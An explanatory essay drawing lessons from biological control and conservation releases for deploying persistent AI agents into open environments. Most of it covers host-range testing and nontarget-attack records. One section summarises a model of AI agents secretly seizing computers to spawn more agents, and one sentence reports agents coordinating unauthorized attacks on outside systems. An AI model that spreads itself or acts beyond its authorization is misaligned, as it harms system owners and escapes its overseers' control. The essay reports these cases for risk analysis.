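# Lessons from deliberate species introductions for releasing AI agents into open environments

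## What deliberate species releases are and why they are compared with AI agents

In a deliberate species release, people move organisms to a new place and set them free. Farmers and governments do it to suppress pests, and conservationists do it to keep species from dying out. People have released thousands of species, with results ranging from the rescue of an industry to the extinction of native animals. Some writers compare these releases with the deployment of AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf and increasingly run on the internet for long periods with little supervision.

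### The vedalia beetle

The best-known success is the vedalia beetle, a small red and black lady beetle. In the 1880s the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, was destroying California's young citrus industry. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Bug That Saved California*, growers washed their trees with whale oil, steamed them, burned infected limbs and set off gunpowder. Federal entomologists ran hundreds of pesticide trials and found no mixture that killed the insect without harming the tree. In Australia the scale insect was rare because other insects ate it. Hoddle's *Biological Control of Icerya purchasi with Rodolia cardinalis in the Galapagos* describes later cage experiments near Adelaide that confirmed this. More scale insects survived to adulthood on branches where cages kept their enemies out.

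Charles Valentine Riley, the US government's chief entomologist, proposed bringing those enemies to California. Federal rules restricted spending on foreign travel, so his colleague Albert Koebele sailed in August 1888 under cover of an international exposition in Melbourne. Riley expected most from a parasitic fly, and Koebele shipped 12,000 of them. That October, Koebele also noticed a beetle eating the scale insects in a garden in north Adelaide, and he shipped some of those too. Hoddle counts 129 beetles in three shipments, while Smithsonian magazine gives 164. When Koebele wrote to him about the beetle, Riley replied that the fly was much more promising. The beetle saved the orange groves, although the fly does survive in California's cooler coastal districts.

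Daniel Coquillett, the entomologist who received the shipments in Los Angeles, released the beetles in a tent around one infested orange tree. By April 12, 1889, they had eaten enough of the scale insects that the tent was opened, and they spread to the neighboring trees. Two months later, 228 growers had received 10,500 beetles from that orchard. J.R. Dobbins, a grower in the San Gabriel Valley, started with 35 beetles in February and had given away 65,000 by June 1. At the end of July, Dobbins posted a notice that there were none left, because the scale insects had collapsed and the beetles with them. The campaign took about 18 months and, by Hoddle's account, cost $1,500.

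Two traits explain much of the beetle's success. It eats the cottony cushion scale, that insect's close relatives, and almost nothing else, so hungry beetles had little choice but to seek out the pest. It also breeds faster than its prey, with 8 to 12 generations a year compared with 3 or 4. Its descendants still control the scale insect in California. The exceptions have come when growers sprayed insecticides, from DDT in the 1940s to newer compounds around 2000, that disrupted the beetles and let the pest rebound.

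### Three kinds of release

The vedalia campaign is the model for classical biological control, which Mills (1990), in *Biological Control, a Century of Pest Management*, defines as importing and releasing a natural enemy from the native home of a foreign pest. A pest that reaches a new continent usually leaves its enemies behind and multiplies without them. The aim is for the imported enemy to establish, meaning that its population sustains itself, and to keep suppressing the pest without spraying or further releases. The method can protect wild species as well as crops. In 2005 a gall wasp reached Hawaii and began killing the native wiliwili tree, and in 2008 researchers released an African wasp whose young eat the gall wasp. Mark Wright, an entomologist at the University of Hawaii, told Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* that without the release the tree might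 now be extinct.

Biologists call a species that people release to suppress a pest or weed a "biocontrol agent". To avoid confusion with AI agents, the term used here is *control organism*, and "agent" always means an AI agent.

In a conservation translocation, people move organisms and release them elsewhere to benefit the species itself or the ecosystem that receives it. The release site is usually within the species' former range. Conservationists may add animals to a population that has shrunk too far, or return a species to a place where it has died out, as they did with gray wolves in Yellowstone National Park. To save the California condor, biologists captured every remaining wild bird, bred them in zoos and began releasing their offspring in 1992. The usual worry in such projects is that the released animals will die out, whereas people who release a biological control organism also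 have to worry that it will thrive and cause harm.

Assisted colonization is a conservation translocation that moves a species outside its historic range to rescue it, typically from a climate that is making the old range unlivable. Australian conservationists have tried it with the western swamp tortoise, and others have tried it with the Florida torreya, a conifer from the southeastern United States. The risk is closer to that of biological control than to that of other conservation work, because the species is placed among plants and animals that have no history with it.

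### How opinion changed

For most of the twentieth century, supporters of biological control promoted it as a risk-free alternative to pesticides, even though some introductions had already harmed native species. The rosy wolfsnail, a predator that Hawaii imported in the 1950s, drove some native snails to extinction. A weevil released across the United States to eat invasive thistles also ate native ones, including the threatened Pitcher's thistle. In New England, a parasitic fly brought in to control cabbage pests killed native silk moths. Cane toads introduced to Australia spread far beyond the cane fields and poisoned native predators.

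These harms to native species became a central concern of the field only in the late 1980s and the 1990s, because of a handful of influential studies. George Heimpel, who studies biological control at the University of Minnesota, described the change to Undark as a sort of paradigm shift. Governments regulated releases much more heavily, and researchers began to test each candidate carefully on species other than its target that it might attack. Both recorded attacks on such species and releases themselves became less frequent. Heimpel is among those who now think the caution has gone a little too far, since leaving an invasive pest alone can also destroy native species.

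The vedalia beetle's release in the Galápagos Islands shows how much the procedure changed. Cottony cushion scale appeared there in 1982 and was soon damaging at least 62 native plant species. In 1996 a technical committee concluded that insecticides could not solve the problem and recommended the beetle, which by then had a century-long record of success. Researchers at the Charles Darwin Research Station still built a quarantine laboratory before importing beetles in 1999 and testing 16 insect species as possible prey. The larvae could complete their development only on insects of the target's kind. Permission was granted in 2002, and beetles were then released on 11 islands. In one heavily infested stand of mangroves, the pest declined sharply within 12 weeks.

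A survey in late 2009 found no sign of the beetle attacking other insects, either in the wild or in large field cages. Hoddle, who took part in the survey, presents the results as preliminary. The survey also found beetles on Champion, an island where nobody had released any. The planners had known from the start that the beetle could probably spread through the archipelago unaided. In practice, permission to release it on 11 islands also allowed it to reach others.

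### Persistent AI agents and open environments

An AI agent does more than the chatbots most people know, which answer a question and stop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as a language model inside a loop, in which the system plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. The model produces only text, which surrounding software turns into actions such as running a program or sending a message. The software then feeds the outcome back to the model. The loop lets an agent try a different approach when the first one fails, and its exact course of action depends on what it encounters along the way.

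A *persistent AI agent* is one that keeps running over days or longer, holds memory and credentials, and acts through its tools without step-by-step instructions. It is idle most of the time. As Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains, an event such as an incoming message or a timer wakes the agent, which works for a while, saves a record of what happened, and goes idle again. This cycle repeats indefinitely, and each new stretch of work inherits the stored information and permissions. Reid and colleagues treat persistence as a risk factor in itself, since over time such agents can accumulate resources, reputation and information that no one considered when deciding to deploy them.

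Consumers now use systems of this kind. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026, and extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported at the launch that each dot has its own cloud computer with a web browser and can connect to over 4,000 apps through plugins. In one everyday use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The owner makes only this one decision, and no one watches the searching and reading that come before it.

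Where an agent works matters as much as how long it runs. An *open environment* is a setting whose other inhabitants and conditions the releaser neither controls nor can list in full. The Galápagos and the public internet are both open environments. A company's internal system for processing insurance claims may not be one if the company runs every agent in it and can change any part. Reid and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for settings where agents meet with no shared authority over them. They advise deployers in such settings to assume that any counterparty could be hostile, since a deployer may not know whose agent is on the other side of a transaction, or whether it is an AI at all.

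What agents encounter on the internet also changes quickly, partly because of the agents themselves. Reid and colleagues cite British research on the add-on tools that agents use to reach outside services. The share of these tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, and coding agents wrote most of those. An inventory of the environment made before an agent's release would go out of date within months.

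### Why people compare the two

Species releases are compared with AI agents because in both cases someone relies on earlier tests to place a thing that acts by itself where its maker or releaser cannot supervise every action. Coquillett could watch the beetles under the tent, but nobody could follow each of them once they reached 228 growers' orchards. Similarly, a developer can test a persistent agent on thousands of tasks but cannot foresee every website, message or other agent it will meet.

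Tests of control organisms and AI agents also have a similar limit, because they cover only what someone chose to include. Before a modern release, biologists list the native and commercially important species that a control organism might plausibly attack, then expose it to them in confinement. A deployer who does not know which agents its own will encounter can do something similar. Reid and colleagues suggest building plausible counterparties and testing against those, but warn that the value of the exercise depends heavily on the deployer's assumptions about how the real ones work.

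Explicit comparisons between species releases and AI have so far mostly been short commentary. DiscoPosse's blog post *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026) uses the toad's history as a cautionary tale. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) likens the spread of agents to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms some 500 million years ago, and an opinion essay on GeekWire lists invasive species among the features that large-scale AI shares with ecosystems. *Modelling the Threat from AI*, an academic paper, argues that machines able to seek energy and reproduce could become invasive and unpredictable at levels of intelligence well below superhuman. That argument concerns a possible future technology and does not settle what people releasing today's agents should do.

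The main exception is the formal model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which adapts a standard model of population growth to AI agents that secretly take over computers and use them to launch more agents. If the agents collaborate, a larger group is better at breaking in, so there can be a critical population size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this pattern in animals the strong Allee effect. OpenAI's agents had already coordinated unauthorized attacks on outside systems, so the concern has some basis. But Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not offer it for precise predictions. It also borrows only one mechanism from ecology and does not draw on the history of what people released, what they expected and what happened.

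Lessons from that history can therefore fail to apply to AI agents wherever software differs from living things. For instance, a company can often shut down an agent that runs on its own servers, but it has no such control over a released beetle. How far the comparison goes depends on how well predictions made before releases held up, why some releases were irreversible while others died out or could be removed, and which of the practices that biologists developed in response would also work for AI agents.

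## Testing before release and how well its predictions held

Before releasing an insect to control a weed, biologists test it on a few dozen plant species, since they cannot test every plant on a continent. They use the results to predict how the insect will behave outdoors. The record of these predictions is most complete for weed control, because governments feared that plant-eating insects would damage crops and required tests on them long before they required tests on insects that eat other insects.

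### Choosing which species to test

Biologists start in the weed's home region, where they search old records and survey wild plants to see what a candidate insect lives on. Today they usually reject a candidate found on several groups of plants. If a candidate looks specialized, they draw up a list of test plants from the country where they hope to release it, and the choice of plants limits how accurate their forecast can be.

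Most testers build the list of test plants by the centrifugal phylogenetic method, which the biologist A. J. Wapshere set out in 1974. They begin with the weed's closest relatives and work outward through its genus and family to more distant plants. The reasoning is that a specialized insect recognizes its food plants by particular traits, such as scent and chemistry, and related plants tend to share those traits.

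The US Department of Agriculture (USDA)'s *Field Release of Ceratapion basicorne* (2019) illustrates the rings. It assesses a weevil for use against yellow starthistle, a spiny Mediterranean weed that infests 16 to 20 million acres of western North America and poisons horses. The weed's nearest relatives there include other weeds of its own genus, two native wildflowers that botanists have moved to a separate genus, and safflower, an oil crop. The next ring includes artichokes and the native thistles of the genus *Cirsium*, six of which have federal protection. Lettuce and sunflowers are more distant members of the same family.

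Testers also include crops and rare plants, but rare plants are hard to test. Permits to collect endangered species are difficult to get, and seed-eating insects must be tested on plants that are already bearing fruit. Researchers often test a common relative instead. In *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants*, Park, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2024) tried another method with a weevil that eats the seeds of houndstongue, an invasive weed. They collected scent and cut a few flowering stems from four protected plants and one very rare one, then let female weevils choose between the arms of a Y-shaped tube. The weevils preferred houndstongue to all five plants. They also avoided the combined sight and smell of each rare plant when the other arm was empty.

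### From cage tests to a forecast

Testing itself begins with the no-choice test, in which researchers shut the insect in with a single plant species, so that it must eat that plant or starve. Sometimes they place newly hatched larvae directly on the leaves, which takes away the mother's choice of where to lay her eggs. The plants on which the insect can complete its life cycle make up its *fundamental host range*, and those it uses in the field make up its *realized host range*. Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues wrote in *Successes We May Not Have Had* (2014) that they knew of no properly tested case in which the realized range was wider than the fundamental one.

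Two further tests help researchers estimate the realized range. In a choice test, they put the weed and other plants in one large cage and record where the insect feeds and lays eggs. In an open-field test, they grow the plants near one another without a cage, so the insect can also leave. Before a release, they can run an open-field test only where the insect already lives, because an uncaged test in the new country would itself be a release. They then combine the results with what they know about where each plant grows and when it flowers to forecast which plants the insect will attack, how badly, and whether the attacks would continue once the weed is gone.

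Before two leaf beetles were released in North America to control purple loosestrife, a European wetland plant, researchers tested them on 47 plant species in Europe and 15 in American quarantine. In no-choice tests, where the beetles were offered only one plant species, they fed and laid eggs on several relatives of the weed, including the North American natives winged loosestrife and swamp loosestrife. In a first open-field test in Europe, beetles that had survived the winter ignored both native plants. In a second trial, newly emerged adults stripped the purple loosestrife bare and then ate 30 to 40% of the leaf surface of the two American species. The researchers forecast limited attacks on those two plants by newly emerged beetles.

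Releases began in 1992, and the beetles did feed on both plants for a time. They also fed on two plants unrelated to loosestrife, a rose and silverweed, which nobody had forecast. They stopped attacking the unrelated plants as the loosestrife declined. On winged loosestrife, observers found a few egg masses but no older larvae, although larvae had grown to adulthood on it in the laboratory.

Confined tests tend to overstate the risk because they place the insect directly on the plant. Kumaran and Raghu (2024), in *Can genomic signatures guide the selection of host-specific agents*, describe four steps in using a host: the insect must find the right habitat, find the plant, accept it, and be able to develop on it. A no-choice test skips the first two steps and strongly pressures the insect to accept the plant by offering it no other. In the field, the insect may never meet the plant, because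 the two live in different places or are active in different months. If they do meet, the weed the insect prefers is often growing nearby.

An insect can damage far more plant species in laboratory tests than in the field. *Update on recent biological control releases against invasive plants* (Moran, Pratt and Smith, 2022) reports that the starthistle weevil damaged 8 of 53 plant species in the laboratory but only yellow starthistle in the field. Florida wanted to use a South American leaf beetle against tropical soda apple, a pasture weed, but there was concern that it would attack eggplant, which belongs to the same genus. Caged beetles laid an average of 68 eggs on the weed and 0.2 on eggplant, and a few larvae in Argentina grew up on eggplant. Researchers then searched 30 unsprayed eggplant fields in four South American countries and found no beetles. They also planted eggplant in an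 open-field test, where the beetles left it alone. Florida released the beetle, which spread across the state, and growers have reported no damage.

### The worldwide record for weeds

Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, gathered every recorded case they could find of nontarget attack by organisms deliberately released against weeds up to 2008. They counted attacks on native plants and on useful ones, such as crops and ornamentals, if they happened outdoors and not in an experiment. They left out insects that attacked only other invasive plants closely related to the target.

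Of 457 control organisms, 60 (13.1%) had attacked nontarget species. Many organisms were released in several countries or against several weeds, for a total of 1,517 releases, of which 122 (8.0%) led to nontarget attack. Because some releases led to different kinds of attack on different plants, the review lists 132 distinct cases.

These cases differ greatly in seriousness. In 19 cases, swarms of insects that had exhausted the weed chewed on unrelated plants nearby, but they could not breed on those plants and the damage stopped within days or weeks. In 58 cases, the insects spilled over onto relatives of the weed. They could often develop on these plants but could not sustain a population without the weed. The 43 cases of sustained attack matter most, because the insect could live on the nontarget plant indefinitely, even without the weed. There was too little evidence to classify the other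 12.

The review classes 70 of the 132 cases as predicted or predictable from information available before release. In 21 of those 70, biologists had underestimated the extent of the attack. That leaves 49 cases, or 37% of the total, in which the evidence indicated the right plants and roughly the right amount of damage. This count is generous, because "predictable" is judged in hindsight and includes attacks that no one forecast at the time.

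Of the 62 unpredicted cases, 58 involved plants that nobody had tested, and four involved plants that researchers had tested and judged safe. Hinz and colleagues conclude that a better choice of test plants could have avoided more than 90% of the unpredicted attacks. That seems optimistic, because most of the 19 cases of short-lived damage to unrelated plants were also unpredicted, and a test list that works outward from the weed's relatives would rarely include a rose when the target is loosestrife.

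The four tested plants that insects attacked anyway show how a test itself can go wrong:

- The seed beetle released against broom attacked tree lucerne, and a gall wasp released against an Australian wattle attacked another wattle that people grow commercially. In both cases researchers had run only choice tests. Seeds and buds are available for a short time, and an insect that emerges when the weed has none to offer faces a no-choice test in the field.
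- The gorse pod moth attacked three other foreign plants in New Zealand. Researchers had tested one population of the moth, but the insects they released included a second population with a different host range.
- A leaf beetle released against parthenium weed fed on sunflowers because pollen from the weed had landed on their leaves and stimulated it to eat.

None of the four releases did significant harm to the plants involved, and all date from before 1992. These cases are why the 2019 review recommends judging safety by no-choice tests. A choice test is more realistic as long as the choice exists in the field.

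Hinz and colleagues also compared three eras of testing. Until 1960, researchers tested little or checked only that crops were safe. From 1961 to 1990 they tested more of the weed's relatives, but usually ones from its home region. After about 1990 they increasingly included plants native to the country of release. The table shows the change from the earliest era to the latest, with the review's P value for the trend. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the underlying rate had not changed, and researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

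| Measure | Until 1960 | 1991–2008 | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control organisms that caused any nontarget attack | 18.2% | 9.9% | 0.061 |
| Releases that caused any nontarget attack | 14.8% | 5.3% | below 0.001 |
| Control organisms that caused sustained attack | 12% | 1% | 0.021 |

The falls by release and in sustained attack are statistically significant, but the fall by organism, the figure people most naturally quote, is not. The review gives its P value as 0.061, which may be too low. The test statistic is 3.51 with two degrees of freedom, which gives a P value of about 0.17, while 0.061 is the value for one degree of freedom.

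Better tests are only one possible reason for the decline. The reviewers also credit stricter import rules, and part of the decline may appear only because some attacks by recently released species had not yet happened or been published. The reviewers left out releases after 2008 for this reason, but it also applies, more weakly, to releases from the early 2000s. But they think they undercounted attacks by the unspecialized insects of the early period, because few people documented them, and this would make the true decline steeper.

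The forecasts also improved. Between the second and third eras, the share of cases on untested plants fell from 54% to 16%, and the share of predictable cases rose from 33% to 70%.

### How much harm the attacks did

A released insect can attack a plant species without reducing its numbers. A flea beetle released against leafy spurge also fed on a native spurge that grew among the weed. In 1999 it damaged 87% of the native spurge plants, and 36% of the heavily eaten ones died. By 2002 the beetle had cut leafy spurge from more than half of the ground cover to less than 6%. The native spurge population had grown from 31 plants to 542, and fewer than 3% showed any damage.

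Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, graded each recorded impact on a five-step scale adapted from one that New Zealand's regulators use. "Minimal" means occasional feeding, and "minor" means damage from which the plants recover. "Moderate" and higher grades mean harm to the plant's population, and "massive" means rapid decline or the loss of a species.

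Of the 512 organisms released against weeds by May 2012, 43 had impacts on other plants that could be graded. The worst impact was minimal for 33 of these and minor for six. The other four, or 0.8% of the 512, harmed populations of plants closely related to the weeds they were meant to control. These four were three thistle-eating weevils and the cactus moth, which reached Florida from the Caribbean.

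The 2019 review reached a similar figure, putting the share of releases that could harm whole populations of nontarget plants below 1%. The agreement does not make the figure secure, because both counts rest largely on the same published reports.

### Recalculating the rates

These percentages are shares of all the organisms released. Many released organisms die out, and an insect that dies out in its first winter provides no evidence of whether its host-range forecast was right. Suckling and Sforza note that about 36% of the organisms released against weeds in New Zealand failed to establish. If the same share of the 457 had failed everywhere, about 292 would have remained, and the 60 that attacked nontarget species would be 21% of them instead of 13.1%. The share represented by the four that harmed populations would rise from 0.8% to 1.2%. The true correction is probably smaller, since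 an organism that fails in one country may succeed in another.

For 652 of the 1,517 releases in the 2019 review, the underlying catalogue includes how abundant the organism became. About 85 of those 652 (13%) led to nontarget attack, compared with 8.0% of all releases. The rate was similar whether the organism became common or stayed scarce, which suggests that forecasts of host range do not fail merely because the insect thrives.

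How thoroughly researchers monitor releases changes the figures more. Of the 50 organisms New Zealand had released by 2008, eight (16%) had attacked nontarget plants. But researchers had systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and eight of 33 is 24%. New Zealand's surveys are probably the most thorough in the world, and no comparable count exists for other regions. If the rate among surveyed organisms held for all 457, about 111 would have attacked nontarget plants, nearly twice the recorded 60, but nobody knows whether it held. Hinz and colleagues acknowledge that records too often come from chance observations, and that their proportions may be too low.

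The rate of severe harm is less vulnerable to this problem. Suckling and Sforza accept that most programs never studied what happened after release, but they think a serious decline would rarely have escaped notice. That is plausible for a conspicuous thistle in Nebraska but less so for an obscure herb in a region with few botanists, and the 2019 review suggests that thin monitoring may be one reason for the low rates in Africa and Oceania. Detecting a population decline takes counts over several years or a model of the plant's life cycle. Even among the 193 recorded impacts that Suckling and Sforza collected, 53 had too little information to grade.

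A worldwide average also mixes places with very different risks. North America has many native relatives of its invasive thistles, and people deliberately released or redistributed all three of the harmful weevils there. By 2014, biologists had released 118 organisms against weeds in the United States, and three out of 118 is about 2.5%, roughly three times the world figure. Counting by organism also gives each harmful organism the same weight, however many species it attacks. Suckling and Sforza thought one of the thistle weevils might attack about 28 native species.

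### The thistle weevil

In 1968, the United States released the weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* against invasive thistles of the genus *Carduus*. The weevil feeds in the flower heads and destroys the seeds. When researchers first collected it in Europe, they found it on thistles of four genera, including *Cirsium*, to which many native American thistles belong. But they tested only one native *Cirsium* species, and only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it.

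The reason was that officials wanted to protect crops, and the weevil passed the tests for crop safety. Ranchers and farm agencies saw thistles as a problem, and nobody had to assess the weevil's effect on native ones. The National Environmental Policy Act followed in 1970 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. Hinz and colleagues write that, in hindsight, the release would clearly violate the Endangered Species Act. The weevil has since contributed to the decline of Platte thistle, a sparse species of the Great Plains. Population models predict that it will also push the threatened Pitcher's thistle closer to extinction.

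The failure with *Rhinocyllus* was mainly one of values, because evidence that it would eat native thistles was available but no one with authority counted such damage as a harm. A more careful test would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on the result.

A second thistle weevil, *Larinus carlinae*, fits this explanation less well. Canada released it in 1990, when native plants were already being considered, after tests on five native *Cirsium* species. The tests indicated that attack was unlikely, but the weevil went on to attack several native thistles, including Pitcher's thistle. Here too, European records had shown it developing on several genera of thistles, and the researchers gave more weight to a limited set of laboratory results than to its behaviour in the wild. Of the 21 cases in which biologists underestimated the extent of an attack, 19 involved *Rhinocyllus*,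 *Larinus* or a third thistle weevil in North America.

The same mistake can happen with a plant that no one thought to test. Australia released a sap-sucking bug in 1995 against lantana, a thorny shrub, and it became a pest of fiddlewood, a popular garden tree. When researchers later surveyed the bug's home region in Mexico more thoroughly, they found it living on fiddlewood at low density. If they had known this earlier, they would probably have tested the tree.

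### Predators and parasitoids

Insects released against other insects have a weaker record of testing than those released against weeds. Most are predators or parasitoids (insects whose young grow in or on a single host and kill it). *Exotic biological control agents* (Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, 2016) recounts that early practitioners thought a broad diet was an advantage, because an enemy with other food could survive while the pest was scarce. Australia, an early regulator, began testing the host range of such insects only in the 1980s, when tests on weed-eating insects were already common.

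The rosy wolfsnail, which drove native Hawaiian snails to extinction, is the extreme example of what can follow from releasing a predator with a broad diet. The best-documented insect example is the parasitic fly *Compsilura concinnata*, which Americans first imported at the start of the twentieth century to attack the gypsy moth. Researchers have since found it in sawflies and in at least 200 species of native moths and butterflies from 15 or more families, and they have measured declines in some of the moths.

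Hajek and colleagues cite a finding that 16% of 313 parasitoids introduced into North America against insects that undergo full metamorphosis had attacked nontarget hosts at least occasionally. In Hawaii, 22% of 243 control organisms had done so, and every one that did had arrived before 1967. These rates are close to the 18.2% for weed-eating organisms released before 1960, so they are not good evidence that insect-eaters are more dangerous as a class. They mostly reflect a time when few people tested either group for effects on wild species.

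The difficulty of forecasting is better evidence of a difference between plant-eaters and insect-eaters. Relatedness predicts a parasitoid's hosts less well than it predicts a plant-eater's, so a test list based on Wapshere's method can miss likely victims. Testers now try to add insects that share the pest's habitat or season, even if they are not related to it. In *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes*, the ecologist Daniel Simberloff judged that methods for assessing direct attacks by plant-eaters had steadily improved and appeared adequate, while attacks by insect-eaters remained harder to predict.

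Measured harm also looks small for organisms introduced to control insects and their relatives. Hajek and colleagues cite a worldwide review that found measured effects on native species from only eight of the more than 2,000 such organisms. Critics reply that hardly anyone has looked, while supporters say there was probably little to find. Hajek and colleagues expect closer study to find more effects, at least locally, but point out that closer study of the pests would also find more. The effects of old introductions may never be known, because nobody counted the native insects beforehand.

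### Useful organisms kept out

Testing can also wrongly exclude an organism that would have done good and little harm. These errors are harder to count because nobody can observe what a rejected insect would have done after release. Hinz and colleagues compared test results with outcomes for five past releases that succeeded against major weeds in the United States, and concluded that regulators would refuse all five today.

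| Control organism and US release year | Recorded effect on the weed | What would block it today |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf beetle against St. Johnswort, 1945 | Infestations in California fell to less than 1% of more than 800,000 hectares | Attacks an ornamental of the same genus |
| Gall mite against field bindweed, 1989 | Cut the weed's biomass by over 95% in many parts of Texas | Breeds on two federally protected relatives |
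| Two leaf beetles against purple loosestrife, 1992 | Cut biomass by 90% at several stands in Oregon and Washington | Feed on crepe myrtle, a garden shrub |
| Stem weevil against Dalmatian toadflax, 1996 | Patches thinned and broke up, and 15% disappeared | Can develop on a plant listed as endangered in Ohio |
| Leaf beetle against tropical soda apple, 2002 | Cut density by up to 90% within two to three years in dense stands | Can occasionally develop on eggplant |

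The St. Johnswort beetle attacked a native relative of St. Johnswort in California, as later tests would have led biologists to expect, but that plant remains common. California at first refused entry to the loosestrife beetles because of the risk to crepe myrtle. Researchers in Oregon then set out crepe myrtles at increasing distances from a stand full of beetles. Heavy defoliation stopped within 30 meters, and damage was close to zero at 50, so California allowed releases in the northern part of the state. The experiment was possible only because other states had already released the beetles.

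Hinz and colleagues chose the five cases because they had turned out well, so the cases cannot show what share of refused organisms would be safe. Two of the five have not yet faced the hardest test. Bindweed's vulnerable relatives grow almost entirely in California, which has never allowed the bindweed mite in, and the toadflax weevil had only recently appeared there. Hinz and colleagues would want more field results on both before deciding. Several members of the team also work on developing control organisms, and they favor giving regulators more room to weigh benefits. Still, the cases show that a rule against any organism that feeds on a valued plant in a cage would have kept out at least three that did no lasting harm.

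Regulators appeared to be applying such a rule. An expert committee declined to recommend a second leaf beetle against soda apple, although its host range was narrower than the released beetle's. The second beetle laid an average of only 0.1 eggs on eggplant, and none of its larvae developed there.

The best-documented refusal concerns the starthistle weevil, *Ceratapion basicorne*. The same committee recommended its release, but USDA turned it down because it might harm safflower. The weevil could develop on safflower in no-choice tests, but it did not attack the crop in any of five open-field experiments where it could choose between plants, three in the original petition and two that followed. No one had reported it from safflower in the parts of Europe and Asia where both occur. Hinz and colleagues could not establish whether officials had considered the field results.

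USDA later reversed the decision. The agency had put a draft assessment out for comment in March 2009 and received one reply, which raised no specific problem with the weevil. The final version, published in August 2019, found no risk of larval damage to any native North American plant, and at most a small risk that adults would feed and lay eggs on one rare mountain species that seldom grows near starthistle. That September, USDA announced a finding of no significant impact (Federal Register, 2019). According to UC Weed Science, a University of California publication, the permit followed in October, 35 years after a survey in Turkey first collected the weevil as a candidate.

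Researchers released the weevil at three California sites between 2020 and 2022, beginning in the Central Valley. USDA had warned that it was difficult to predict how much the weevil would reduce yellow starthistle (AgroPages, *USDA OKs using non-native weevil on yellow starthistle*, 2019). It was also uncertain where the weevil could live. In December 2024, Barker was still comparing North American climates with that of the weevil's native range, and wrote that better predictions would require knowing more about what it needs to develop and survive (*Climate matching models for Ceratapion basicorne*, 2024).

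## What testing left out: movement, evolution and knock-on effects

Host-range tests show what an organism will eat, but not how far it will travel, who might carry it, whether its descendants will behave differently, or how its success will affect other species. When the United States released the tamarisk beetle to control an invasive shrub, biologists predicted the beetle's diet correctly, but most of the other forecasts that officials relied on to protect an endangered bird were wrong.

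### A correct forecast of diet

Tamarisk, or saltcedar, is a Eurasian shrub or small tree that Americans planted in the nineteenth century for ornament and erosion control. It now covers at least 360,000 hectares along western rivers, where it burns fiercely and crowds out native willows and cottonwoods. The USDA began looking for its natural enemies in 1986. The most promising was a leaf beetle of the genus *Diorhabda*, whose larvae and adults strip the foliage. Some trees die after several summers of this damage.

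*Tamarisk Biocontrol Efforts Get Evolutionary Boost* (Fernandez, 2012) reports that many years of laboratory tests showed the beetle would feed and reproduce only on tamarisk. *Tree-eating beetle gains ground in US West, raising concerns* (Fonseca, 2019) reports that 18 years after the first open releases, the beetles were still not known to eat anything else.

The difficulty was the southwestern willow flycatcher, a small songbird that prefers to nest in dense willows. Dams, water diversion and invasive plants had removed much of that habitat, and many of the birds had moved into tamarisk. The US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the flycatcher as endangered in 1995, a few months before USDA had planned to release the first beetles. According to a 2018 notice to landowners from the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of USDA that issues release permits, just over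 half of the bird's known breeding territories rely on tamarisk or on a mixture of tamarisk and native plants.

A beetle that ate only tamarisk could therefore harm a bird that nested in the plant. Officials recognized this risk before releasing any beetles. Dudley and Bean, who worked on the beetle program and support it, write in *Tamarix Biocontrol, an Endangered Bird and Regulatory Dysfunction* that the program was halted over worries that nests might overheat without leaf cover and that the tamarisk might die before native trees could replace it. In response, the government decided to keep the beetle and the bird apart.

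### Distance and latitude as barriers

A 2017 order from the US District Court for the District of Nevada, *Center for Biological Diversity et al v. Vilsack et al*, describes the conditions. USDA promised to put its beetles at least 200 miles from any tamarisk where flycatchers nested, and it dropped planned sites in Arizona and southern Nevada. The beetles would spend a year in field cages before release, followed by two to three years of monitoring before any general distribution. The Fish and Wildlife Service had doubts about how fast the beetles would travel, but accepted the plan in 1999 because of these conditions.

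The first open releases followed in 2001. The beetles came from Fukang in northwestern China and Chilik in Kazakhstan, both at about 44 degrees north. Stahlke, Bitume and colleagues (2021) report in *Hybridization and range expansion in tamarisk beetles (Diorhabda spp.)* that the beetles established at northern sites but failed below the 38th parallel, in California and Texas. Dudley and Bean record that the beetles on the Humboldt River in Nevada, one of the northern sites, expanded from 2 hectares to 200 in 2003 and to more than 10,000 in 2004.

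The southern failures were caused by day length, not food. The beetles stop breeding and go dormant for the winter when the days shorten to a certain length. In *Seasonal Timing of Diapause Induction Limits the Effective Range of Diorhabda elongata*, Bean, Dudley and Keller (2007) found that half the beetles went dormant at a day length between 14 hours 50 minutes and 15 hours 8 minutes, depending on temperature. Summer days are shorter farther south, so beetles from Kazakhstan that emerged in Texas went dormant while the weather was still warm, used up their reserves and died before spring. Bean and colleagues predicted that early dormancy would make it harder for the beetles to establish south of the 38th parallel.

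Researchers and regulators drew opposite conclusions from the failure. Researchers saw a gap to fill, because heavily infested southern rivers still had no control organism. They collected four more populations from Uzbekistan, Tunisia, Crete and mainland Greece and released them mainly in western Texas. Dalin, Bean and colleagues (2010) found in *Seasonal Adaptations to Day Length in Ecotypes of Diorhabda spp* that southern beetles produced up to four generations a year at sites below the 38th parallel, while northern beetles produced one or two.

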